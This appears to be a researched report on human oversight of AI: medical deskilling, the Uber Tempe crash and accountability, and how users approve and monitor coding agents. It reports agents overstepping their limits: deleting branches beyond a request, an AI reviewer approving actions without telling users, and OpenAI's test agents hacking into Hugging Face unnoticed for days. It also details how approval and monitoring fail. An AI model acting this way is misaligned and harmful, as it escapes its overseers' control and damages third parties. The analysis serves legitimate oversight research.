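All these tests treated people's skills as fixed, but working with AI for several years may change them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) studied this among doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Earlier psychological research gave them reason to expect that AI might either train doctors by showing them what they overlook or let their skills decay.

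A study compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. According to The Decoder, the study covered 1,443 of these colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. HMP Global Learning Network gives the plausible range for this drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the link with AI remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI.

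Loss of skill is a serious possibility, but the worrying evidence so far is this one study, which doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with AI, and something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the number of procedures per day. The study involved a single AI system and only experienced doctors, so trainees might react differently. Scimex notes that the researchers stressed the limits of an observational design. But *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy a reassuring signal.

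A loss of unaided skill would not necessarily leave patients worse off. Scimex mentions numerous trials in which AI increased the detection of adenomas, so a centre where the software always works might still find more of them overall. The harm would occur when the software is unavailable and, less visibly, when it makes an error.

The second drawback is the one that concerns oversight. When software that marks growths on a screen misses one, the only safeguard is a doctor who is also searching. Suppose the AI misses 100 growths and the doctor would notice 50 of them. If the doctor's unaided detection fell by about a fifth, as it did in Poland, the doctor would notice only 39, and 61 growths would remain instead of 50. Nobody at the centre would notice the decline as long as the combined results stayed good. Bainbridge's point about unused skills applies more strongly here, because a doctor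 who monitors AI needs those skills for every patient, not just in an emergency.

Loss of skill could also distort studies that compare results with and without AI. In MASAI, the same radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. In PRAIM, at least 108 of the 119 radiologists contributed to both groups. If reading with AI had made them worse at reading without it, the benefit of AI would look larger than it was. If they had learned from the AI, it would look smaller than it was. Neither effect necessarily occurred, but this kind of comparison can't detect either one.

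Experts quoted by The Decoder call for regular practice without AI and for monitoring of doctors' performance. Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, an essay on smart stethoscopes, recommend that doctors compare the machine's interpretation with what they hear themselves. Schlicker and colleagues add that judging before consulting the AI might preserve diagnostic skill, although it makes the examination longer and didn't improve accuracy in their experiment. If AI does help doctors find more adenomas, every practice session without it gives some patients a less thorough examination, which is an argument for practising on recordings instead.

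## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: who answers when oversight fails

Someone overseeing a self-driving car may have only a few seconds to act, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's reading can look again or ask a colleague. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across the street, KPBS (2019) reported. The car was driving itself, and Uber's safety driver, who was employed to watch the road, was looking down. She later pleaded guilty to a crime, while Uber faced no criminal charges. The case is a good test of accountability because both the driver and the company could probably have prevented the death.

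### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own experimental driving software, along with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car was doing about 44 mph on a dry, lit road when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 350 feet ahead.

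| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, soon predicted to stay in the next lane | |
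| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and held back braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turned the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous locations, so it treated her as a new object with no direction of travel even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although it trained its safety drivers for this and the drivers told investigators that it happened routinely.

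### What Uber left to the driver

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had the software wait one second if avoiding a collision would take harder braking than they allowed, mainly anything above 0.71 g. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the driver was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her.

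If the hazard remained after that second, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though braking harder might have saved a life by reducing the speed of impact.

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking systems, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had these systems switch off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both engineering problems before Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash.

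Volvo simulated the crash with its own automatic braking system switched on, in 20 versions that varied how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the outcome. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove the same model at a dummy on a closed course, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

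### How much time a driver needed

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The range depends on when the driver would first have seen her, because the car was in a curve until 3.9 seconds before the impact. The lower figure looks cautious because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time remaining, although a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one at constant speed. A calculation based on distance gives a driver leaving the curve about 2.6 seconds to start braking.

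Nineteen minutes before the crash, the software alerted the driver that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. One routine handover does not establish how fast she could have responded in an emergency, but it gives a rough idea. The final alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. A three-second response would have been too late even if the car had warned her as soon as it recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, or if she had received Volvo's own warning, which would have sounded at 2.5 seconds. An alert at the first detection might have given her time, but the software would have had to sound one for every unidentified object beside the road.

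By the time the driver looked up, the car did not have quite enough road left to stop. Uber's arrangement could therefore work only if the driver was already watching. A driver who has been looking elsewhere must also work out what is in the road and which way it is moving before taking over.

### How Uber supervised its drivers

Uber required safety drivers to watch the road and the software, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet, which meant occasionally looking away from the road. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded these events. Uber removed the second employee to put more cars on the road, reasoning that the tablet had made the task simple enough for one person. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors'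 affiliate Cruise, used two people.

The driver had completed at least three weeks of training and driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. During the crash trip, her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap earlier on the stretch of road where the crash happened. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no such activity.

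Uber banned phone use and had a camera pointing at the driver, but managers seldom watched the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found that 18 drivers had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Their video reviews usually followed a report of misconduct. Nobody had reported this driver, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos. Uber had given her a performance award a few months before the crash. Its self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

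The NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to automation complacency, much the same as the learned carelessness that develops when a system rarely fails. This probably explains part of her distraction, since most people would come to believe after 73 uneventful trips that the car could drive itself. But she had been looking down at the console before the car reached a public road that evening, which is hard to attribute to attention fading during a long watch. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention does not excuse it either, because the car had been in autonomous mode for only 19 minutes since she last took control.

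### One guilty plea

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, on undisclosed terms, so their claim never reached a court. The local prosecutor's office, which had worked with Uber on a road safety campaign, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, the Yavapai County Attorney announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable.

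In 2020 a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Because of the plea, no jury decided how much her employer's choices should count in her favour.

The NTSB did examine those choices. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause, and listed several contributing factors:

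- Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency;
- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs;
- Arizona's weak oversight of self-driving tests.

The wording lists the driver first, but most of the report's criticism and all six of its recommendations concern Uber and the regulators. Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission or submit a safety plan before testing with a person in the car. The state required only that someone be able to direct the vehicle if necessary, so it largely treated the safety driver as a substitute for regulation.

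### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the cases where people blame a human for the behaviour of an automated system that the person had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral* crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. This can happen by accident or by intention. An Observer column reproduced on Memex puts Uber's safety driver in the same position as the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots in an Air France crash.

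Uber's driver does not fit Elish's definition very well, because she had considerable control and neglected her task. She could see the road, and touching the brake or the wheel would have disengaged the software at once. A police officer in the same car could make out a pedestrian from 637 feet away in the same lighting. The company had forbidden phones, and nothing forced her to look at hers. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, she clearly had causal power, and she would have had enough knowledge of the situation if she had looked up.

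It would fit better if the driver had been watching attentively and a pedestrian had stepped out from behind a parked van 1.2 seconds before the impact. The car would still have suppressed its braking for a second, and no driver could have reacted in time to make up for it, so blaming her for the death would have meant holding her responsible for Uber's design.

The concept fits the way the law distributed blame in Tempe better than it fits the driver's own conduct. Her responsibility did not reduce anyone else's. Uber knew that some of its drivers used their phones and rarely checked the others, yet it had removed the second employee and disabled the Volvo's automatic brakes. It would have been reasonable to hold the driver responsible for looking away and Uber responsible for making safety depend entirely on her attention. Criminal law held only the driver responsible. She was partly at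 fault, but she also absorbed legal consequences that might otherwise have reached Uber as well.

The decision not to charge Uber is defensible. Criminal law is arguably a poor tool for judging engineering decisions. Uber's engineers had reasons for each choice, and prosecutors would have had to prove that the company's conduct was criminal rather than just careless. But this leaves open who should answer for those choices. A civil trial can divide fault between a driver and a company, as a Florida jury did in another case in 2025.

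### A Florida jury divides the fault

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, through Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries. Unlike Uber's driver, McGee was a customer, so no employer had trained him to oversee the car.

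In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, which left McGee with the larger share. The award against Tesla consisted of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the total, so the amount Tesla owes depends much more on the jury's view of its conduct than on its share of the fault.

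Tesla blamed McGee alone, saying he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The plaintiffs argue that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash, according to Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing the company because the jury considered the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three state attorneys general want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce them to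 about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in November 2026, and Tesla was again blaming the driver's recklessness, according to Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

Whatever happens on appeal, dividing fault as the jury did suits these cases better than looking for a single culprit. Both drivers looked away because of a phone, and the Florida jury could hold that against McGee and still consider what Tesla had led him to expect. The percentages are much less certain, because no formula converts an overstated product name and a dropped phone into 33 and 67 percent, and another jury might have chosen quite different figures. Dividing fault this way also requires a trial, and Tesla has since settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits, according to Jalopnik's account of reporting by Electrek.

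### Britain removes the duty to watch

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance some of the questions about who is responsible for a crash. Once the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and is not criminally liable for how the car drives while it is driving itself. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car drives. Regulators can fine it or withdraw its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it withholds safety information from them or gives them false safety information.

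The car can prompt the user to take over, but it must give a warning and keep driving safely during a set transition period. If the user does not respond, the car must handle that safely too. An alert 0.2 seconds before an impact would not count as a handover.

But the Act would not have protected Uber's driver. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without someone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. Uber's car needed someone to do that, so she would still have been the driver in law, with a driver's liabilities. The same would have been true of McGee, since Autopilot requires constant supervision. The Act protects people by ending their duty to oversee the car, so it does little for those who still have that duty, and they are the most likely to end up in a moral crumple zone.

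The Act does address the confusion that the Florida plaintiffs complained of. Companies may not market a vehicle in Britain in a way that suggests it can drive itself unless the government has authorised it to do so. It then has to be clear to buyers, as well as to courts, whether the driver must watch the road. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so no one has yet seen how these rules work after a serious crash.

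### Feeling responsible with only one option

The law can assign responsibility to overseers whether or not they feel responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of choices a system offers overseers affects how responsible they feel. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time, the drone got into difficulty and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always displayed six actions, but an AI had greyed out those it classed as unsafe, so different groups could select six, four, two or one. In the last video, every available action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

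Participants with only one option felt less responsible than those with more, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood the situation less well. People with two options felt about as responsible as those with four or six. According to the abstract, participants' views of the AI's responsibility did not change with the number of options, but the results section lists a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. Views of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

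People with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI had left them only the right answer in the first nine videos. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in accuracy. Faas and colleagues recognise that these results could tempt a company to let its software make the decision and add one pointless alternative, so that the overseer feels responsible without improving the outcome. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

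The participants came from an online recruitment platform and presumably had little experience flying drones, and no real person could get hurt. The experiment also measured only how responsible people felt, and a driver who feels blameless may still be at fault. Still, the results suggest that feeling responsible depends on having a real choice, much as philosophers say being responsible does, and Uber's driver had that choice throughout the trip.

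### Who could have prevented the death

Whether oversight provided accountability in Tempe depends on whether it led to the people who could have acted differently. Apart from Herzberg's own decision to cross, the NTSB's findings point to these opportunities:

| Measure | Who controlled it | Evidence that it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | The driver | An attentive driver had 2 to 4 seconds to start braking |
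| Keeping the Volvo's automatic brakes on | Uber, with Volvo's help | Avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulations |
| Software that remembers an object's path and expects people to cross anywhere | Uber | In Uber's own simulation, braking began more than 4 seconds before the original impact |
| A second employee in the car | Uber | Untested, but could have spotted Herzberg or discouraged phone use |
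| Regular checks of the cabin video | Uber | Untested, but earlier checks had caught 18 drivers |
| Reviewing safety plans before allowing tests | Arizona | Untested |

Uber controlled most of these measures. That does not settle how much blame it deserves, and the driver had the last and simplest opportunity to prevent the crash. But Uber's decisions applied to its whole fleet of test cars, not only to her trip, so replacing her with another driver would have left the next pedestrian almost as dependent on one person's attention. After the crash, Uber corrected the main weaknesses by putting a second employee back in the car, keeping the Volvo's automatic braking switched on, and installing a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It had made all these changes by December 2018, well over a year before the driver was charged, so her prosecution cannot have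 prompted them.

Having a human at the wheel gave prosecutors an obvious person to charge, and she was one of the people who could have prevented the death. Her presence did not help investigators identify the others, for which they needed the software's logs, the cabin video and the company's internal records. The NTSB used these to trace the crash to decisions made months earlier, but it has no power to assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its report in lawsuits for damages.

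## AI agents: approving and monitoring many actions

Someone who uses an AI agent may have to judge hundreds of actions in a day, whereas Uber's safety driver had one car to watch. An agent carries out a task by running code, editing files or using websites, and any of these steps can go wrong. Most of the evidence on how people oversee agents comes from software development. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the American AI developer Anthropic, sampled agent actions from other companies' use of Anthropic's models and found that nearly half were in software development. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve almost every action it proposes. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands in an experiment, paid testers approved most of those too.

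### How an agent asks for permission

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent can read the project's files without asking. Before it runs a command that deletes branches, it displays the command and waits. The developer can approve the command once, refuse it, or grant standing permission for commands of that type. They can also interrupt the agent while it works, and later read a log of what it did or compare the code before and after.

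A developer is in the loop when the agent must ask permission before acting. After granting standing permission, the developer is on the loop only while they keep watching.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar real case, in which the agent set out to delete branches on a shared server although the developer may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The command was plausible because it was related to the request. Unlike an outside reviewer, the developer knows what they meant, but that helps only if they read the command closely enough to notice the difference.

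Some agents give users less control than others. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five products in May and June 2026. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, asked for the user's approval by default, but ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, so users could not approve or refuse its actions there. Claude sometimes let an AI reviewer approve an action without telling the user, even when the user had selected "Needs approval". In one test, it created an email draft this way.

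*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that users of two browser agents could not take part once the agent had started. Most of the 30 let the user stop them, but some offered no finer control. Such products limit what Sterz and colleagues call the overseer's causal power, however attentive the overseer is.

### What people approve and what they miss

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Sixty-two percent of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

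Most commands are harmless, so users may be right to approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they review plans more carefully than commands. That is plausible, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

Anthropic also measured the detection rate, using 1,053 professional testers hired by a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

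Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its classifier for reviewing commands automatically. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers had approved 800 of those, and they refused only six that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so human review added very little.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default, and the experiment has weaknesses. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. They also lacked a developer's main advantage, which is having thought of the task. Anthropic does not report their false override rate, the share of harmless commands they refused. Even so, a command chosen to be clearly dangerous should be easier to spot than one that deletes slightly more than the user intended.

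Auto mode did less well on that subtler kind of error. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who reads the prompt can correct this mistake. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

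Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety checks flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, perhaps according to the task, and an AI model graded the harm.

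Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting. If the mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to ordinary approval prompts. Most users of these plans therefore no longer approve every action, and those who still do either chose to or have an employer that requires it.

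An employer that does require approval can easily overestimate its control. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the organisation's policy states. It calls for evidence such as how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice a planted error. Without such evidence, the log shows only that a named person approved the command, and that person could be held liable for something they never read.

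### How much time approval takes

Refusing a harmless command does little damage, because the agent can usually try another way. The main drawback of approving each action is the time it takes the reviewer. If an agent proposes *n* actions an hour and each takes *s* seconds to review, the reviewer needs *n·s/60* minutes per hour of the agent's work. The table assumes 15 seconds per action, which is enough to read a short command but not a long script.

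| Actions per hour | Reviewing time per hour | Time available per action if one person does nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 60 | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
| 240 | 60 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 600 | 150 minutes | 6 seconds |

At 240 actions an hour, reviewing is a full-time job. At 600, the organisation needs two and a half reviewers for one agent, or one reviewer who spends six seconds on each action. Even 60 actions an hour, the rate in the second row, is demanding over a week. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, which at that rate would mean 1,200 decisions and five hours of reviewing. The reviewer could not do that work in one block, because the agent stops and waits for each decision.

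Reviewing only the actions that matter most would save nearly all of this time. In Anthropic's sample of actions by other companies' agents, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 600 actions an hour, that is about five actions, which a reviewer could check in 15 minutes at three minutes each. But something has to sort the actions first, and if it wrongly marks a dangerous action as not needing review, the reviewer never sees it. Actions that are harmless individually can also do damage together.

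### How oversight changes with experience

Users seem to discover these limits for themselves. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published before auto mode became the default, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until the agent stops.

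Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This may well be true of many users, but the figures have other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who were unhappy with the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the most experienced group consists of people who liked it.

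Users do not always interrupt an agent because they have caught an error. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic did not test what share of planted errors experienced users catch while monitoring, so there is no figure to compare with the 13.6 percent for approval.

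Most turns give a user little to monitor, since the median lasts about 45 seconds. But by January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from about 25 minutes the previous October. People were also less involved in complex work. Among other companies' agents, at most 67 percent of actions in highly complex tasks had some human involvement, compared with at most 87 percent in the simplest ones.

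An agent can make monitoring easier by stopping to ask when an instruction is unclear. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. However, *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programming sessions by researchers outside the company, found that users interrupted more often, in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, while Claude Code asked in about 3 percent. The two studies covered different users and grouped the sessions differently, so both findings may be accurate for their own data, but an organisation should not rely on the agent to ask.

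In *SWE-chat*, when developers left all the coding to the agent, the code they saved introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone, and 3.2 times the rate of code that people and the agent wrote together. Developers may give agents different work from the work they do themselves, so this does not prove that closer involvement prevents vulnerabilities, but it shows that users who step back need another way to find them.

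### What 17 developers checked and skipped

Usage data record clicks but not what people look at. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about how they oversee programming agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Twelve developers used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

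Developers did much of their oversight before the agent acted. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted a plan with it, and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people put their effort into a few early decisions.

The developers rarely watched the agent at work. Most never looked at its written reasoning, and those who did only skimmed it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

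Review of the finished code got the most attention, but how much depended on what was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was hard because they had not written the code, there was a lot of it, and each time the agent fixed one problem they had to check everything again in case it had changed something else. To cope, they used four shortcuts:

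- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file names and lists of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Tests are probably the best of the four, since a test can fail, but they only catch mistakes in the cases they cover, and sometimes the agent writes them. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying, because developers then check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that they "looked legit".

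These interviews cast doubt on the idea that frequent interruptions reflect close monitoring. But the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks that they could check at the end, and agents have since taken on longer tasks. The study also relied on the developers' own accounts and did not count the errors they caught. The developers were experienced and worked mostly at well-resourced companies, so less expert users probably check less.

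Reading logs afterwards has its own difficulties. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The assistant was a chatbot that took no actions, but the task was similar to reading an agent's logs. The tutors had to comment on only five conversations a week, yet they found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer used the comments to update the assistant only once. A better interface made the work more interesting but did not remove this doubt, and overseers who never see a result have little reason to keep reading closely.

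### Does the design of agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems follow from how companies design agents. The overseer is usually also the user, who wants the task finished, so each approval prompt delays them. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. The paper says that "oversight degrades the overseer": users who approve many routine prompts get into the habit of approving, and the less of the work they do themselves, the less they know about its current state. Over time they may also lose the skill to judge the work, as doctors might with diagnostic AI.

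Their most original point is about training. Developers often use people's approval as a signal that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that describe their work that way, even if nobody intends it. Those descriptions will then get even less scrutiny.

The evidence for these claims varies. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about habit well, although it happened within a single session and may disappear after a night's sleep. Evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other uses of AI. The training loop is a reasonable prediction, but Mitchell and colleagues do not document an agent that has changed in this way. They also cite the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote, so the two papers are not independent.

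Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out. They partly accept that better tools would help but doubt that explanations and fuller logs are enough, because a tired reviewer will not read those either.

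Anthropic defends the move away from step-by-step approval, arguing that an overseer instead has to be "in a position to intervene when it matters". It advises lawmakers against requiring approval of every action because this would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. The results with planted commands and the calculation of reviewing time both support this advice. Article 14 of the AI Act is also compatible with the advice, since the article does not generally require approval of each output.

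But being able to intervene helps only if someone notices the problem in time. A developer who sees an agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the file, but stopping it after it has emailed a customer or published a password doesn't undo the harm. Mistakes in software are also unusually easy to catch and fix, because developers can test code and undo changes before anyone uses it. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift to monitoring may be slower or take another form in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

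The two sides disagree more about what experienced users are doing now than about what to do. Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve human attention for decisions that need it, and they suggest letting people review related actions together. But they would see the growing use of automatic approval as a sign of fatigue, while Anthropic sees it as a sign of skill. An experiment could help settle this by planting errors in the agents' work and counting how many the people monitoring it stop before any damage is done. Without one, the case against having people approve every routine action is much stronger than the case that monitoring works.

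### When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Organisations that run many agents at once depend on logs and automatic alerts, and three incidents in 2026 show how long this information can take to reach a person. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing internally for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion began on 11 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

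Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to the police, but it did not know whose agent it was, The Record writes. OpenAI did not know either. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that same day. On 19 July OpenAI discovered an attack on its own internal systems and began to cancel the stolen credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some Hugging Face credentials that had turned up in the investigation. OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

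OpenAI therefore took nine days to learn what its own agents had done, and needed the victim's help to do so. On 21 July, it disclosed its part in the attack (OpenAI, 2026). In its later technical report, OpenAI states that the guardrails it uses in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If correct, this is reassuring about those products, but OpenAI made the claim after the event and about its own system. The claim also implies that OpenAI was monitoring the agents most capable of hacking less closely than its public chatbots. OpenAI has promised better alerts, automatic monitoring of its agents' written reasoning, and a central team to respond to incidents.

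Outside reviewers cannot settle why OpenAI took so long to connect its agents with the attack. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of the incident from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore covers what the agents did, but not the week in which OpenAI failed to make the connection.

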